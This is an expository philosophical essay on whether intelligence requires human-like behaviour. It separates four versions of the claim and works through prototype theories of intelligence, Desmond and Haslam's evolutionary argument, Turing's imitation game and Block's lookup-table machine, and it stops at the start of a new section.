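# Does intelligence require behaving like a person?

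## The claim and four things it can mean

The question of whether intelligence requires human-like behaviour comes up in the philosophy of mind and in the study of animals and computers. Humans are the standard example of an intelligent thing, and children learn the word mostly by hearing adults apply it to other people. Some writers think that resembling people is part of what "intelligent" means. The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam, in *What is intelligent life?*, call intelligence "primarily a synonym for humanness". They think the word refers to a set of separate traits, such as toolmaking, planning and skill with symbols, that helped human ancestors survive and that occur together almost exclusively in modern humans.

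Others reply that this confuses intelligence with the example by which people came to recognise it. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) object to tying general intelligence to success at the tasks and in the surroundings that people happen to favour, since those are a tiny part of what is possible. They call this anthropocentric, meaning that it treats the human case as the standard for every case. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Intelligence is a very difficult concept and many people have different definitions*, a biologist similarly objects to calling an animal dumb because it cannot do what another does, when it has adapted to something else.

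Desmond and Haslam would agree with much of this. They think people measure other creatures against themselves when they use the word "intelligence", and that this is unfair to animals such as sea otters. So a writer can hold that human-likeness is part of the concept of intelligence and also regret it. This is one sign that we need to separate the possible meanings of "intelligence requires behaving like a person" before arguing for or against it.

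### Four claims

Human-like behaviour is behaviour of the kind that people typically show, including their style, habits and mistakes. Four different claims connect it with intelligence:

- The evidence claim: human-like behaviour is a reason to think that a thing is intelligent.
- The sufficiency claim: whatever behaves in a human-like way is intelligent.
- The necessity claim: nothing is intelligent unless it behaves in a human-like way.
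- The constitutive claim: behaving in a human-like way is part of what the concept of intelligence is, as being unmarried is part of the concept of a bachelor.

Here, as is usual in logic, a sufficient condition guarantees the thing in question, and a necessary condition is one without which the thing cannot be present. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* illustrates both with an elephant. If every elephant has a trunk, then being an elephant is sufficient for having a trunk, and having a trunk is necessary for being an elephant.

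Only the constitutive claim is about the concept, and none of the others entails it. For example, one thing can be evidence of another without being part of what that other thing is. The same encyclopedia entry describes Solange, who can almost always tell which seminars will be good. Her presence is excellent evidence that a seminar is good, but it isn't part of what a good seminar is, and the best seminar of the year could be one she missed because she was ill.

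Being a whale is sufficient for being a mammal, but a person could understand the word "mammal" without ever having heard of whales. Philosophers have taken the same position about behaving like a person and being intelligent. French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, accepted that a machine able to pass for a person under unrestricted questioning would have to be intelligent, but he denied that this told anyone much about intelligence in general. He thought an extremely intelligent thing might fail the test because it didn't answer the way a person would.

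Something can be necessary for a thing without being part of what we mean by it. Human beings cannot live without oxygen, but people talked about human beings for thousands of years before any chemist isolated the gas, so oxygen can hardly have been part of what they meant.

The constitutive claim does entail the necessity claim, because if human-likeness is part of the concept of intelligence, nothing can be intelligent without it. It does not entail the sufficiency claim, just as being unmarried is part of the concept of a bachelor but does not make a woman one. A single intelligent thing that did not behave like a person would refute both the necessity claim and the constitutive claim, but the constitutive claim would remain unproved even if every intelligent thing in the universe happened to behave like a person.

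Confusing these claims leads to bad arguments. In Turing's imitation game, a judge questions a hidden machine and a hidden person and must say which is which. Critics have called the game chauvinistic, arguing that some intelligent creatures could not hold a conversation with us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that this objection works only against someone who thinks passing is necessary for intelligence. It reads Turing as claiming only that passing would give us good grounds for believing a machine is intelligent.

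### Two features that always occur together

In each example so far, one thing guarantees another but not the reverse. Suppose instead that intelligence and human-like behaviour each guaranteed the other. The constitutive claim might then seem to follow.

It would not, and the standard illustration comes from the philosopher Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951). The extension of a general term is the class of all the things it is true of. Quine observed that "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are perhaps alike in extension but unlike in meaning. If so, every animal that fits one phrase also fits the other. But one phrase is about an organ that pumps blood and the other is about an organ that filters it. Thinking about the word "heart" would not lead anyone to kidneys, so people had to dissect animals to find out whether those with hearts also have kidneys.

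Quine was prudent to say "perhaps", because insects have a simple heart but no kidneys. They have a set of fine tubes that do a comparable job. Zoologists learned something about insects from this exception, and nobody accused them of misusing the word "heart". But if someone reported a married bachelor, listeners would assume that the speaker had misunderstood the word or was joking.

A rough way to tell whether one feature merely accompanies another or belongs to its meaning is to ask what an exception would look like. Suppose every intelligent thing anyone has met jokes, chats and blunders as people do. Then "intelligent" and "humanlike" have so far applied to the same things, but more cases of the same sort will not settle whether the words have the same meaning. For that, one has to ask whether calling something intelligent when it doesn't behave like a person would report a surprising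 discovery about intelligence or misuse the word.

Quine is awkward to cite in support here, because his paper mainly cast doubt on the idea of a statement that is true by meaning alone. "No bachelor is married" looks like one, since replacing "bachelor" with "unmarried man" turns it into a truth of logic. But that replacement relies on the two expressions having the same meaning, and Quine could find no independent account of sameness of meaning. Dictionaries only record a sameness that already exists in usage. Another proposal is that two expressions mean the same when either can replace the other without making a true sentence false. Quine argued that this test is strong enough only if the language contains a word like "necessarily", understood to apply only to statements that are true by meaning, which makes the explanation almost circular.

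Someone persuaded by this will doubt that there is a definite fact about whether human-likeness is part of the meaning of "intelligent". That doubt counts against both the constitutive claim and a flat denial of it. But we can still ask, more modestly, whether competent speakers go by human-likeness or by the other marks of intelligence when something has one without the other, and whether they have good reason to.

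### Like a person in what respect?

"Human-like" is easy to confuse with "human-level". A thing is human-level on a set of tasks if it performs about as well as people do, by whatever method or manner. Imagine two chess programs. One beats grandmasters with moves that no person would consider, and the other reproduces the typical blunders of a weak club player. The strong program exceeds human level at chess without being human-like, and the weak one is human-like while playing worse than plenty of people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare progress in intelligence, for those who believe it runs along a single scale, to climbing a mountain: every hiker who reaches the summit passes the three-quarter mark, but not by the same path. (They doubt that there is any such scale.)

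Even careful writers often slip from "human-level" to "human-like". Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, complain that researchers conflate human intelligence with human psychology at large, yet they introduce the goal of AI research as "human-level (or human-like) intelligence". They also ask how much of human psychology belongs to the concept of human intelligence, and remark that people seldom address this question explicitly. We can compare levels of intelligence without answering it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on language models as alien minds, describes approaches on which a radically non-human intelligence could still be compared with people in reasoning, planning or learning.

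The constitutive claim also depends on which people are the standard of comparison. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence "familiar" to the degree that it thinks like us, and then ask who "us" is. A typical member of a rich Western society will find a hunter-gatherer's intelligence less familiar than a neighbour's. Nobody in this debate wants to conclude that the hunter-gatherer is less intelligent, so a defender of the claim has to take a broad enough sample of humanity and say how close the likeness must be.

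Behaving like a person also differs from producing that behaviour in the same way. Chilson and Schwitzgebel distinguish outward familiarity, which is acting like us on tasks that call for intelligence, from inward familiarity, which is doing so by the same underlying mechanisms. Blockhead, an imaginary creature devised by the philosopher Ned Block, has the first without the second. It looks and acts exactly like a human being, but it only looks up each response in an enormous stored table, with an entry for everything that could happen to it at every stage of its life. Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that less obvious, since Blockhead does at least process information.

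This distinction has divided people in recent arguments about AI. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that present language models, the programs behind chatbots, have general intelligence. They based this on the models' behaviour, which is also how people judge one another. In the reader comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that the same outputs are not enough. To call others intelligent, he wrote, is to think that they are doing something "appropriately similar to what we do", and in appropriately similar ways. His view requires intelligent things to be like people, but mostly in what happens inside them, so someone could accept it and care very little whether a creature's manners, tastes or jokes resemble ours.

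Finally, in the question whether intelligence requires behaving like a person, "person" means an ordinary human being, a member of a biological species. The word also has a moral and a legal sense. In the moral sense, a person is someone whose interests and rights others must respect. In law, a person is anything that can hold rights and duties, so a company can own property and sue. None of these definitions requires human-like behaviour, although moral theories often assume it. *Strange Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the moral puzzles of unhumanlike AI, gives the example of beings that divide and merge at will. Individual rights would be difficult to apply to them because even counting the individuals would be hard. Answering the question about intelligence would not settle what anyone owes to an intelligent thing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that intelligence may matter morally only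 because it goes along with other properties, such as the capacity to feel, and that an unfamiliar intelligence might lack them.

### The visitor

An imagined visitor from another planet helps keep the four claims apart. Within a few years of arriving, it has proved theorems that human mathematicians had not, repaired its damaged ship with materials it found here, and carried out a plan to return home that depended on steps it took years in advance. Otherwise it is nothing like us. It answers a greeting by listing the temperature of each object in the room. It sits through music and jokes without interest, and will spend a week arranging gravel. It never makes a mistake in a long calculation, but it regularly forgets which of two people it met first, even after they explain why this annoys them.

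In the sense defined above, which includes style, habits and mistakes, the visitor is not human-like, though it is at or above human level in mathematics, engineering and planning. A defender of the constitutive claim could say that the visitor is human-like in the respects that count, because some people also prove theorems and mend ships. But if "human-like" covers any successful reasoning, whatever its method or style, the term no longer distinguishes people from other reasoners, and the claim becomes hard to separate from definitions of intelligence that do not mention people.

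The sufficiency claim covers only things that behave like people. The visitor does not, so the claim has no bearing on whether the visitor is intelligent. Concluding that it lacks intelligence would be the same mistake as concluding that a mouse is not a mammal because it is not a whale.

Under the evidence claim, human-like behaviour makes intelligence more likely. By the rules of probability, its absence must then make intelligence less likely, though possibly only slightly. The size of the drop depends on how common such behaviour is among intelligent things. In an invented example, a judge starts with an even chance that the visitor is intelligent, and believes that 1 in 100 intelligent things behave like people, against 1 in 10,000 unintelligent ones. Human-like behaviour would raise this judge's confidence from 50% to 99%, while its absence would lower it only to 49.75%. A second judge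 starts with the same even chance but believes that 90 in 100 intelligent things behave like people, against 10 in 100 unintelligent ones. For this judge, the absence of human-like behaviour would lower confidence to 10%. Nobody knows which judge is closer to the truth, because we have only one planet to go on. Either judge would also have to weigh the evidence of the theorems and the repaired ship against the gravel.

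The necessity claim rules out the visitor, but in what sense depends on where the necessity comes from. If it comes from how the world works, so that anything able to prove theorems and plan for years must also develop something like human conversation and human errors, then the visitor could not exist. Someone who held this view and then met the visitor would have to find a hidden resemblance to people, deny that the visitor was really reasoning, or give up the claim.

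The constitutive claim is that the concept of intelligence itself requires behaving like a person. If so, the visitor could exist exactly as described, with all its abilities, and still not be intelligent. Someone who holds this claim can think just as highly of the visitor's mathematics, but would need another name for what the visitor has. Desmond and Haslam come close to this view when they urge people to study how other creatures, including extraterrestrials, succeed on their own terms. But they also think people ascribe intelligence when someone solves a problem in a way that exceeds their expectations. On that account, the visitor's hosts would probably call it intelligent as soon as they read the first proof, and might stop once they understood how it worked.

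## Intelligence as resemblance to a typical intelligent person

The most direct argument for the constitutive claim starts from how people decide whom to call intelligent. In "The Concept of Intelligence" (1979), the cognitive psychologist Ulric Neisser proposed that they compare someone with an imagined, typical intelligent person, and call that person intelligent if the two are similar enough. People seldom consult a definition when they make this judgment.

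Neisser took the idea from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who studied how people sort things into everyday categories. Most people find a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin is. Rosch thought that people judge other cases by their likeness to the category's typical example, or prototype. Buckley, Hyland and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Prototypical Definitions of Intelligent Engineers*, quote a definition of a prototype as "that instance (if there is one) which displays all the typical properties". There may well be no such instance for intelligence. The typical intelligent person might be articulate, widely read, quick to learn and sensible about money, and real intelligent people usually fall short in at least one of these.

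In *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, Sternberg (1985) summarises Neisser's view that people regard someone as intelligent to the extent that he or she resembles their prototype of an intelligent person. Neisser concluded that no single feature is necessary, so two people can both be very intelligent and have little in common, because each resembles the prototype in different ways. He also concluded that intelligent people need not share any inner quality, because their intelligence consists in the resemblance. If so, being like a certain kind of person is part of what "intelligent" means, which is at least close to the constitutive claim.

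### What people have in mind

Robert Sternberg and three other psychologists tried to find out what the prototype contains, and published their results in 1981. An earlier report, *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (Sternberg, 1980), describes three experiments. In the first, people in a college library, at a supermarket or waiting for trains listed behaviours typical of intelligence, academic intelligence, everyday intelligence or unintelligence. In the second, lay people and experts on intelligence rated these behaviours, including how characteristic each was of an ideally intelligent person. In the third, lay people read descriptions of fictitious people and rated their intelligence.

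The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups together items whose ratings rise and fall together. The lay ratings produced three groups:

- Practical problem-solving, such as reasoning logically and seeing all aspects of a problem.
- Verbal ability, such as speaking clearly and conversing well.
- Social competence, such as accepting others for what they are, admitting mistakes and taking an interest in the world at large.

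Social competence is the best evidence here for the constitutive claim. Accepting others for what they are is a human social virtue, and the imagined visitor who answers greetings with temperature readings shows little sign of it. But the experts' ratings had no social competence group. Buckley and colleagues list the experts' groups as verbal intelligence, problem-solving ability and practical intelligence. Sternberg found the two sets of results surprisingly similar overall, but they differ on social competence, the ingredient that would most clearly exclude the visitor.

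People also seem to use the prototype when they judge themselves and others. In the 1985 study, Sternberg asked participants to rate themselves on a list of behaviours, then correlated each person's ratings with the ratings for an ideally intelligent person. A correlation of 1 would mean that someone's strengths and weaknesses followed the ideal pattern exactly, even if she rated herself two points below the ideal on every behaviour. In the earlier study, people whose self-descriptions were closer to the ideal tended to score higher on an IQ test. This suggests that the prototype is a fair guide to an ability that psychologists can measure in another way, which supports the evidence claim more than the constitutive one.

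A newer survey with a more open question, *Lay Definitions of Intelligence, Knowledge, and Memory* (Coane, Cipollini and colleagues, 2023), asked 402 young American adults what being intelligent meant to them. Their answers mentioned problem-solving but emphasized knowledge, which a creature could have without behaving at all like a person.

The prototype also varies from place to place. *Street Smarts* (Curry, 2021) discusses a study by Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko in the Kenyan village of Usenge. More than 95% of the children there have parasitic illnesses, and children treat themselves and others with herbal medicines. Those who knew more about the remedies tended to do worse on a test of English vocabulary, although their schools teach in English. Many families in the village put little value on formal schooling, and a neighbour might take a child's constant reading as a sign that she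 is a bit dull. An American teacher and the child's uncle could disagree about whether she is intelligent. Curry thinks neither would be wrong, because each judges her by a different prototype.

Curry does find a core meaning that is constant across cultures. Calling people intelligent means saying that they are better than most at solving intellectual problems that the speaker considers worth solving. This meaning uses people as the comparison group, but it doesn't include style, habits or mistakes. One might conclude that everything else in the prototype is specific to a culture and not essential to intelligence.

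Curry rejects that conclusion. He thinks people identify intelligence with the whole local pattern. He borrows a phrase from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom people's "grimaces, gestures and tones of voice" were "the stuff and not the mere trappings" of their mental lives. Taken at face value, Curry's view is the constitutive claim, with a separate version for each community. Whether the visitor is intelligent would then depend on who was judging.

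### Desmond and Haslam's argument

These studies describe the prototype but don't explain why people have one. Desmond and Haslam offer an evolutionary explanation and go further than Neisser by applying it to animals, machines and extraterrestrials.

The argument begins with the separate traits they think the word "intelligence" refers to. A word can exist without there being one thing it names. Chemists once talked about phlogiston, a substance supposedly contained in everything that burns, but it didn't exist. The traits also arose at different times. Desmond and Haslam date sharp stone tools to about 3.4 million years ago and some kind of speech to between 2 million and 500,000 years ago.

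The next premise is that our ancestors benefited from noticing these abilities in one another. An early hominin could not overpower a leopard, but some survived one by methods that had little in common except that they worked, such as digging a covered pit, sharpening a stick or shouting instructions to a friend in a tree. Neighbours who could do this were worth copying and having as allies.

Desmond and Haslam then explain how we notice intelligence. The brain constantly predicts what will happen, and attention goes to whatever doesn't fit. An unexpectedly good solution therefore surprises the observer, who calls it intelligent. People react this way to a slime mould that solves a maze, or to Otto, an octopus who shorted out his aquarium's lights by squirting water at them. They also admire ground squirrels that disguise their scent by rubbing themselves with chewed rattlesnake skin, but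 not the same squirrels when they freeze in front of a car. Freezing is an inherited defence that usually works against predators that notice movement.

They conclude from this that asking whether an animal is intelligent amounts to asking whether it does things as we do, so they equate intelligence with humanness.

The premise about surprise fits this conclusion badly. A slime mould is very unlike a person, and its success in a maze surprises people partly for that reason. Desmond and Haslam also mention move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move astonished professional players because a strong human player would hardly have considered it. If people use "intelligent" for unexpected success, they will often use it for behaviour that is not human-like.

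Desmond and Haslam can answer that these are false positives. "We hallucinate intelligence," they write. But if calling something intelligent only reports the observer's surprise, and the surprise is real, it is hard to see what makes the report false. To call it a mistake, they need another standard, such as humanness, which does not follow from their premise about surprise. Surprise also seems unnecessary, since we go on calling a friend intelligent long after we have learned to expect good ideas from her.

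### When machines succeed

Better evidence for their view comes from when people stop calling something intelligent. Ants seem clever until we learn that they are following chemical trails. The computer scientist Larry Tesler applied the point to computers: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." People treated chess as a mark of intelligence until programs beat grandmasters, and Desmond and Haslam expect the same to happen to medical diagnosis wherever machines become more reliable than doctors. Their explanation is that success no longer surprises us once we can predict it. A defender of the constitutive claim could add that people keep moving the standard to whatever only humans can still do because being human was always the standard.

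But people might also stop calling a program intelligent without caring whether it resembles a person. Before there were chess computers, everyone who played chess well could also hold a conversation, plan a dinner and learn a new game, so skill at chess was good evidence of much wider ability. A program that only plays chess breaks that connection, so a sensible judge gives chess less weight while meaning the same thing by "intelligent" as before. Desmond and Haslam make a similar point about language. A person who speaks in complex sentences can very likely plan dinner too, but only because language is a sign of a human being, and humans are good at planning.

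This view would also explain why human grandmasters kept their reputation for intelligence after a computer beat the world champion in 1997. A person who plays chess well still has the other abilities of a typical intelligent person.

The two explanations predict different reactions as a machine's abilities broaden. People should become more willing to call it intelligent if they are only discounting narrow feats, but should still refuse if they reserve the word for humans. Chess and diagnosis are both narrow, so people's reactions to them cannot show which explanation is right. Chen, Belkin and colleagues are willing to credit language models with general intelligence, which better fits the explanation that people discount narrow feats. But those models also converse like people, so they are an imperfect test.

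### Intelligent people and intelligent octopuses

Neisser's concept was "intelligent person", which we use to compare people with one another. Applying it to an octopus goes beyond that use. A typical healthy person has good colour in her cheeks, walks briskly and sleeps through the night. A healthy oak does none of this, but nobody concludes that oaks cannot be healthy, because the prototype we use depends on the noun the adjective describes.

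In the 1981 experiments, raters considered an ideally intelligent person and judged descriptions of fictitious people. No one asked them about an animal or a machine, so the experiments could not have shown that an octopus must resemble a person to be intelligent.

Even among humans, resembling a typical intelligent person is different from being human-like. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) distinguishes normal human behaviour, which it treats as Turing's reference point, from the exceptional behaviour we usually have in mind when we call someone intelligent. Neisser's prototype is of the exceptional kind. Somebody who matched the average person in every habit and mistake would be perfectly human-like but would not seem especially intelligent. So evidence about whether something resembles a typical intelligent person does not automatically show whether it is human-like.

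A defender can reply that people have no other prototype. When we decide whether to call an octopus intelligent, in practice we judge how much it resembles us. The historian of science Rees, in *Rethinking Intelligence In A More-Than-Human World*, observes that people still commonly assume the most intelligent animals are those that look and behave most like humans. Even among primates, people rank chimpanzees above capuchin monkeys, which use stone tools inventively but are less closely related to us. Researchers compare animals with human infants, and their tests still rely on sight more than on smell or touch.

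This is good evidence about how people apply the word. But Rees describes it as a limitation of our thinking, and that criticism makes sense only if an animal can be more intelligent than its resemblance to us suggests. If intelligence were resemblance to people, it would be correct to rank the capuchin lower for being less like us.

Prototypes also contain features that nobody would defend as part of the concept. A psychology textbook from Macmillan reports that people judge intelligence partly by height, grooming and glasses, none of which is a reliable sign of it. Buckley and colleagues cite research in which children as young as six were more likely to associate being "really, really smart" with boys. If everything in the prototype belonged to the concept, women would be slightly less intelligent by definition. A defender of the resemblance view could count only the features people would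 keep on reflection, but would then need a reason to discard glasses and keep conversational style. The most obvious reason for keeping any feature is that it helps in solving problems or learning.

### Odd numbers

A more general objection applies to any argument that infers a word's meaning from a prototype. In *What some concepts might not be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) asked people to rate how good an example each of several odd numbers was. The participants found this easy and rated 3, for example, as a better odd number than 447. But a whole number is odd if dividing it by two leaves a remainder of one, which is as true of 447 as of 3. Even participants who had just said that oddness does not come in degrees went on to grade the numbers.

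So people can have a prototype for a category even when membership doesn't depend on resembling it. One explanation is that we store two things for such a concept: a core that determines what belongs, and a set of typical features for recognising examples quickly. Good conversation might be a typical feature of intelligence, one that helps us recognise intelligent people without being part of what makes them intelligent.

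The defender can fairly reply that everyone who has been to school can state the rule for odd numbers, whereas psychologists have argued for over a century without agreeing on a rule for intelligence. Intelligence may be more like "furniture" or "fruit". Rosch and Mervis, in *Family Resemblances*, argued that the members of such categories need not all share any one feature, and may instead overlap in various ways, as the faces in a family do. Membership can then be uncertain. *Concepts Don't Work That Way* describes an experiment by McCloskey and Glucksberg in which people said whether, for example, an olive is a fruit, and answered again some weeks later. They changed their minds about 22% of the intermediate cases, against under 3% of the clearest ones. People don't waver like this over whether 447 is odd, but Desmond and Haslam expect readers to accept border collies as intelligent, reject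 shrimp and argue endlessly about birds.

This makes it doubtful that "intelligent" has a hidden definition as neat as that of "odd", but it does not show that the relevant resemblance is to people. Intelligent things might have overlapping abilities to learn, plan and solve new problems, and human style might not matter. Vagueness can also arise without comparison to a typical example. People disagree about who is bald, but not because they compare everyone with a typical bald man.

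The philosopher Jerry Fodor had a different reason for separating concepts from prototypes. *Default Inheritance in Modified Statements* explains that he accepted that we associate prototypes with concepts, but denied that concepts essentially are prototypes, because prototypes do not combine as meanings do. A typical pet fish is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish. Similarly, anyone can understand "intelligent octopus" without imagining an octopus that converses well and admits its mistakes. Fodor's argument is not decisive, because later psychologists have built versions of prototype theory that handle combinations better. But in these versions the noun adjusts the prototype, and if "octopus" can remove conversation and admitting mistakes from the prototype of intelligence, little that is specifically human may remain.

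### Where the word came from

Desmond and Haslam's argument relies heavily on evolutionary history, but the origin of a concept does not determine what it applies to now. For example, until the middle of the twentieth century a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations for a living, but the word now refers to a machine.

*The Problem with “Animal Intelligence”*, an essay in The Hinternet, argues that for most of history people did not think of intelligence as the trait that sets humans apart. Rees traces the modern concept, with its stress on rational problem-solving, to European scholars and gentlemen who took their own experience as the standard. If the close association between intelligence and humanity is that recent, escaping from leopards cannot fully explain it. Desmond and Haslam could still say that noticing clever neighbours is an ancient habit, whatever people have called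 it.

They also argue, without relying on origins, that even today only the human point of view unites the abilities we call intelligence. They compare intelligence to a rainbow, which exists only for someone with the sun behind them at the right angle, and whose bands of colour depend on the kinds of colour-sensitive cells in the human eye. This treats intelligence as a response-dependent concept, meaning that whether it applies to something depends on how suitable observers respond.

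The comparison is a good one, but it doesn't show that intelligence requires resembling a person. A rainbow depends on human eyes and looks nothing like a human being. Desmond and Haslam also say that intelligence, like beauty, is in the eye of the beholder. But people find mountains beautiful, so even if only humans could recognize intelligence, the things they recognized as intelligent might be nothing like them.

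A better defence of this view points to what people infer from the word "intelligent" today. Desmond and Haslam note that if we call a sea otter intelligent because it uses tools, we may assume that it can also count, plan ahead and recognise itself in a mirror. We seem to infer from the label that the otter is human-like. Desmond and Haslam call this leap unwarranted, but they can still hold that "intelligent" means "human-like", even though the inference would then seem to be a good one. They can say that the mistake was applying a word for humanness to an otter in the first place.

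### Retiring the word or widening it

That reply explains why Desmond and Haslam want researchers to study other creatures on their own terms. They expect people to go on calling one another intelligent and see no harm in it, but they want to end the use of intelligence as a measure for other species. They consider saying that each species has its own intelligence, but decide that the word has too many unwanted associations.

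Other writers who dislike measuring intelligence against humans would keep the word but broaden its meaning. The artist James Bridle, quoted in The Marginalian's *Ways of Being* (2023), writes that there are many ways of "doing" intelligence and that it has appeared all over the evolutionary tree. Rees wants the concept to include emotion, play and the body. She is also willing to consider plants such as the mimosa, which folds its leaves when touched and may have a form of memory without having neurons.

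Both camps think it unfair to rate an octopus lower for not being a person. They disagree about whether "intelligent" can be separated from the human example. If it can't, as the constitutive claim holds, Rees and Bridle are giving an old word a new meaning. If it can, they may be correcting a long-standing mistake about what the word applies to, and Desmond and Haslam have less reason to give up the word.

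## Turing's imitation game and the role of the human judge

Before Desmond and Haslam suggested that intelligence depends partly on the observer, the mathematician Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, had written something similar in 1948 and devised a game to go with it. His texts show that he did not intend this imitation game as a definition of intelligence, though people often read it as saying that a machine is intelligent if it behaves so much like a person that nobody can tell the difference. That reading would make him the most famous defender of the constitutive claim. Turing did give humans an important role as judges, which is easy to confuse with making them the pattern that intelligent things must follow.

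### Three versions of the game

The first version of Turing's imitation game used chess. He described it at the end of "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory that *Rethinking Turing's Test and the Philosophical Implications* (Proudfoot, 2020) quotes at length. The game involves two rather poor chess players, A and C, and a third person, B, who operates a "paper machine", a written set of rules for choosing moves that he follows with pencil and paper. Hardly anyone had access to a programmable computer at the time. C sits in a separate room and plays against either A or the paper machine without knowing which. Turing thought that C might find it quite difficult to tell. He had tried a rougher form of the experiment himself, and wrote that playing such a machine feels like pitting one's wits against "something alive".

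The famous version appeared two years later in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), which begins with a game for a man, a woman and a judge. The judge sits in another room, sends typed questions to the other two and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the judge and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the judge would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper a man takes the woman's part, and most readers since have understood the judge's task as telling the machine from the person.

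Typed answers hide the machine's looks and voice, which Turing considered irrelevant, but the judge may raise almost any subject. In his sample questions, the judge asks for a sonnet about the Forth Bridge (the hidden player declines, claiming to have never been able to write poetry), sets a simple chess problem, and asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. After about thirty seconds, the player answers 105,621, but the correct sum is 105,721. Turing didn't comment on the error, but it fits his later point in the paper that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes because perfect arithmetic would give it away.

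Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them after five minutes. He offered these figures only as a forecast, though readers have often treated them as a pass mark. Recent language models have done better than he predicted.

The third version comes from *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a BBC radio discussion between Turing, the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. In this version the machine has to convince a jury that it is a man, and Turing said the jurors should not be experts on machines. When Jefferson asked whether he had a "mechanical definition" of thinking, Turing said he didn't want to give one and could probably offer nothing better than "a sort of buzzing that went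 on inside my head". He wanted only to separate the properties of a brain that matter to the question from those that don't, such as its consistency, which he compared to cold porridge.

### Passing is enough, but failing proves little

Turing was unwilling to define thinking in his 1950 paper. He opened by considering definitions based on ordinary usage, but dismissed them because they would turn "Can machines think?" into a question for an opinion poll. He proposed replacing the question with one about the imitation game.

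Turing then raised an objection to his own proposal. A man who pretended to be a machine would do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would expose him at once. Nobody would conclude that the man couldn't think. So a machine might fail to pass for a man even though it did something that deserved to be called thinking but was "very different from what a man does". Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble us if a machine nevertheless managed to play the game well.

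That reply makes sense only if success counts in a machine's favour and failure doesn't prove that it lacks intelligence. Turing therefore accepted neither the necessity claim nor the constitutive claim, which entails it. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, reads the passage the same way. He argues that Turing must surely have thought a program could act intelligently without being able to speak, because he had designed one of the first chess programs. Turing had already granted French's later complaint that an extremely intelligent thing might fail the test.

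It is less clear how much Turing thought success in the game would prove. Jefferson had said that he would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing replied that this standard, taken to its extreme, would stop anyone from knowing that other people think, since one would have to be the other person to check. He said we avoid this difficulty by a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He expected Jefferson to be impressed by a machine that could discuss its own sonnet, explaining, for example, that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day, and that this means a typical winter's day, not Christmas.

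A convention about when to credit others with thought does not guarantee that they have it. In the broadcast, Turing also admitted that asking whether a machine could pass was "not the same as" asking whether machines think, only near enough for his purposes. So his words fit the claim that passing is evidence of intelligence at least as well as the claim that passing is sufficient for it. But many of his readers took him to mean that anything able to pass must be intelligent, and the best-known counterexample in the debate is aimed at this stronger claim.

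### A machine that looks up its answers

The counterexample is Blockhead, an imaginary creature that looks up every response in a stored table. Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) explained how a version limited to typed conversation would work.

Suppose the test lasts an hour. A person can type only so many sentences in that time, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagines a team of programmers who go through them all and keep those in which one party always responds sensibly. To give the machine a personality, they might write every reply as Block's Aunt Bertha would. They record these conversations on tape. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations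 that begin with those three sentences, picks one and prints the fourth. It continues like this until the hour is up.

A more compact version stores the conversations as a branching tree. The programmers write one reply to each opening remark the judge could make. Below each reply, they add a branch for each thing the judge could say next, again with one reply to each, and so on to the end of the hour. The machine only has to follow the branch that matches the conversation.

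Block roughly estimated the number of possible conversations. There are perhaps 10³⁰ (a 1 followed by thirty zeros) grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and he supposed, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. Each sentence in a conversation then multiplies the number of possible conversations by 10¹⁵. Three remarks from the judge and three replies give 10⁹⁰ conversations, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The hundred sentences that Block allowed for an hour's test give 10¹⁵⁰⁰. The tree is smaller because it stores only one reply to each remark, so only the judge's remarks multiply the branches, but it still needs about 10⁴⁵ branches for three remarks and 10⁹⁰ for six.

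If the programmers have done their work properly, the machine will answer sensibly whatever the judge types. Block concludes that it has no intelligence of its own and that any wit in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compares it to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with White on one board and Black on the other, and copies each opponent's moves onto the other board. Spectators who didn't notice the copying might think he was a genius.

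Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a view he called psychologism. On this view, intelligent things needn't process information as people do. Block gave the example of Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films, and then turn out to have psychological mechanisms very different from ours. He thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call them unintelligent for that reason. He objected to the lookup machine because its processing is so simple, but admitted that he couldn't say exactly how rich processing must be to count as intelligent.

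Block's machine behaves like Aunt Bertha, even digressing as she does. If Block is right that the machine is not intelligent, behaving exactly like a person does not guarantee intelligence. His argument leaves open whether something could be intelligent without behaving like a person.

### Whether it matters that the machine could not exist

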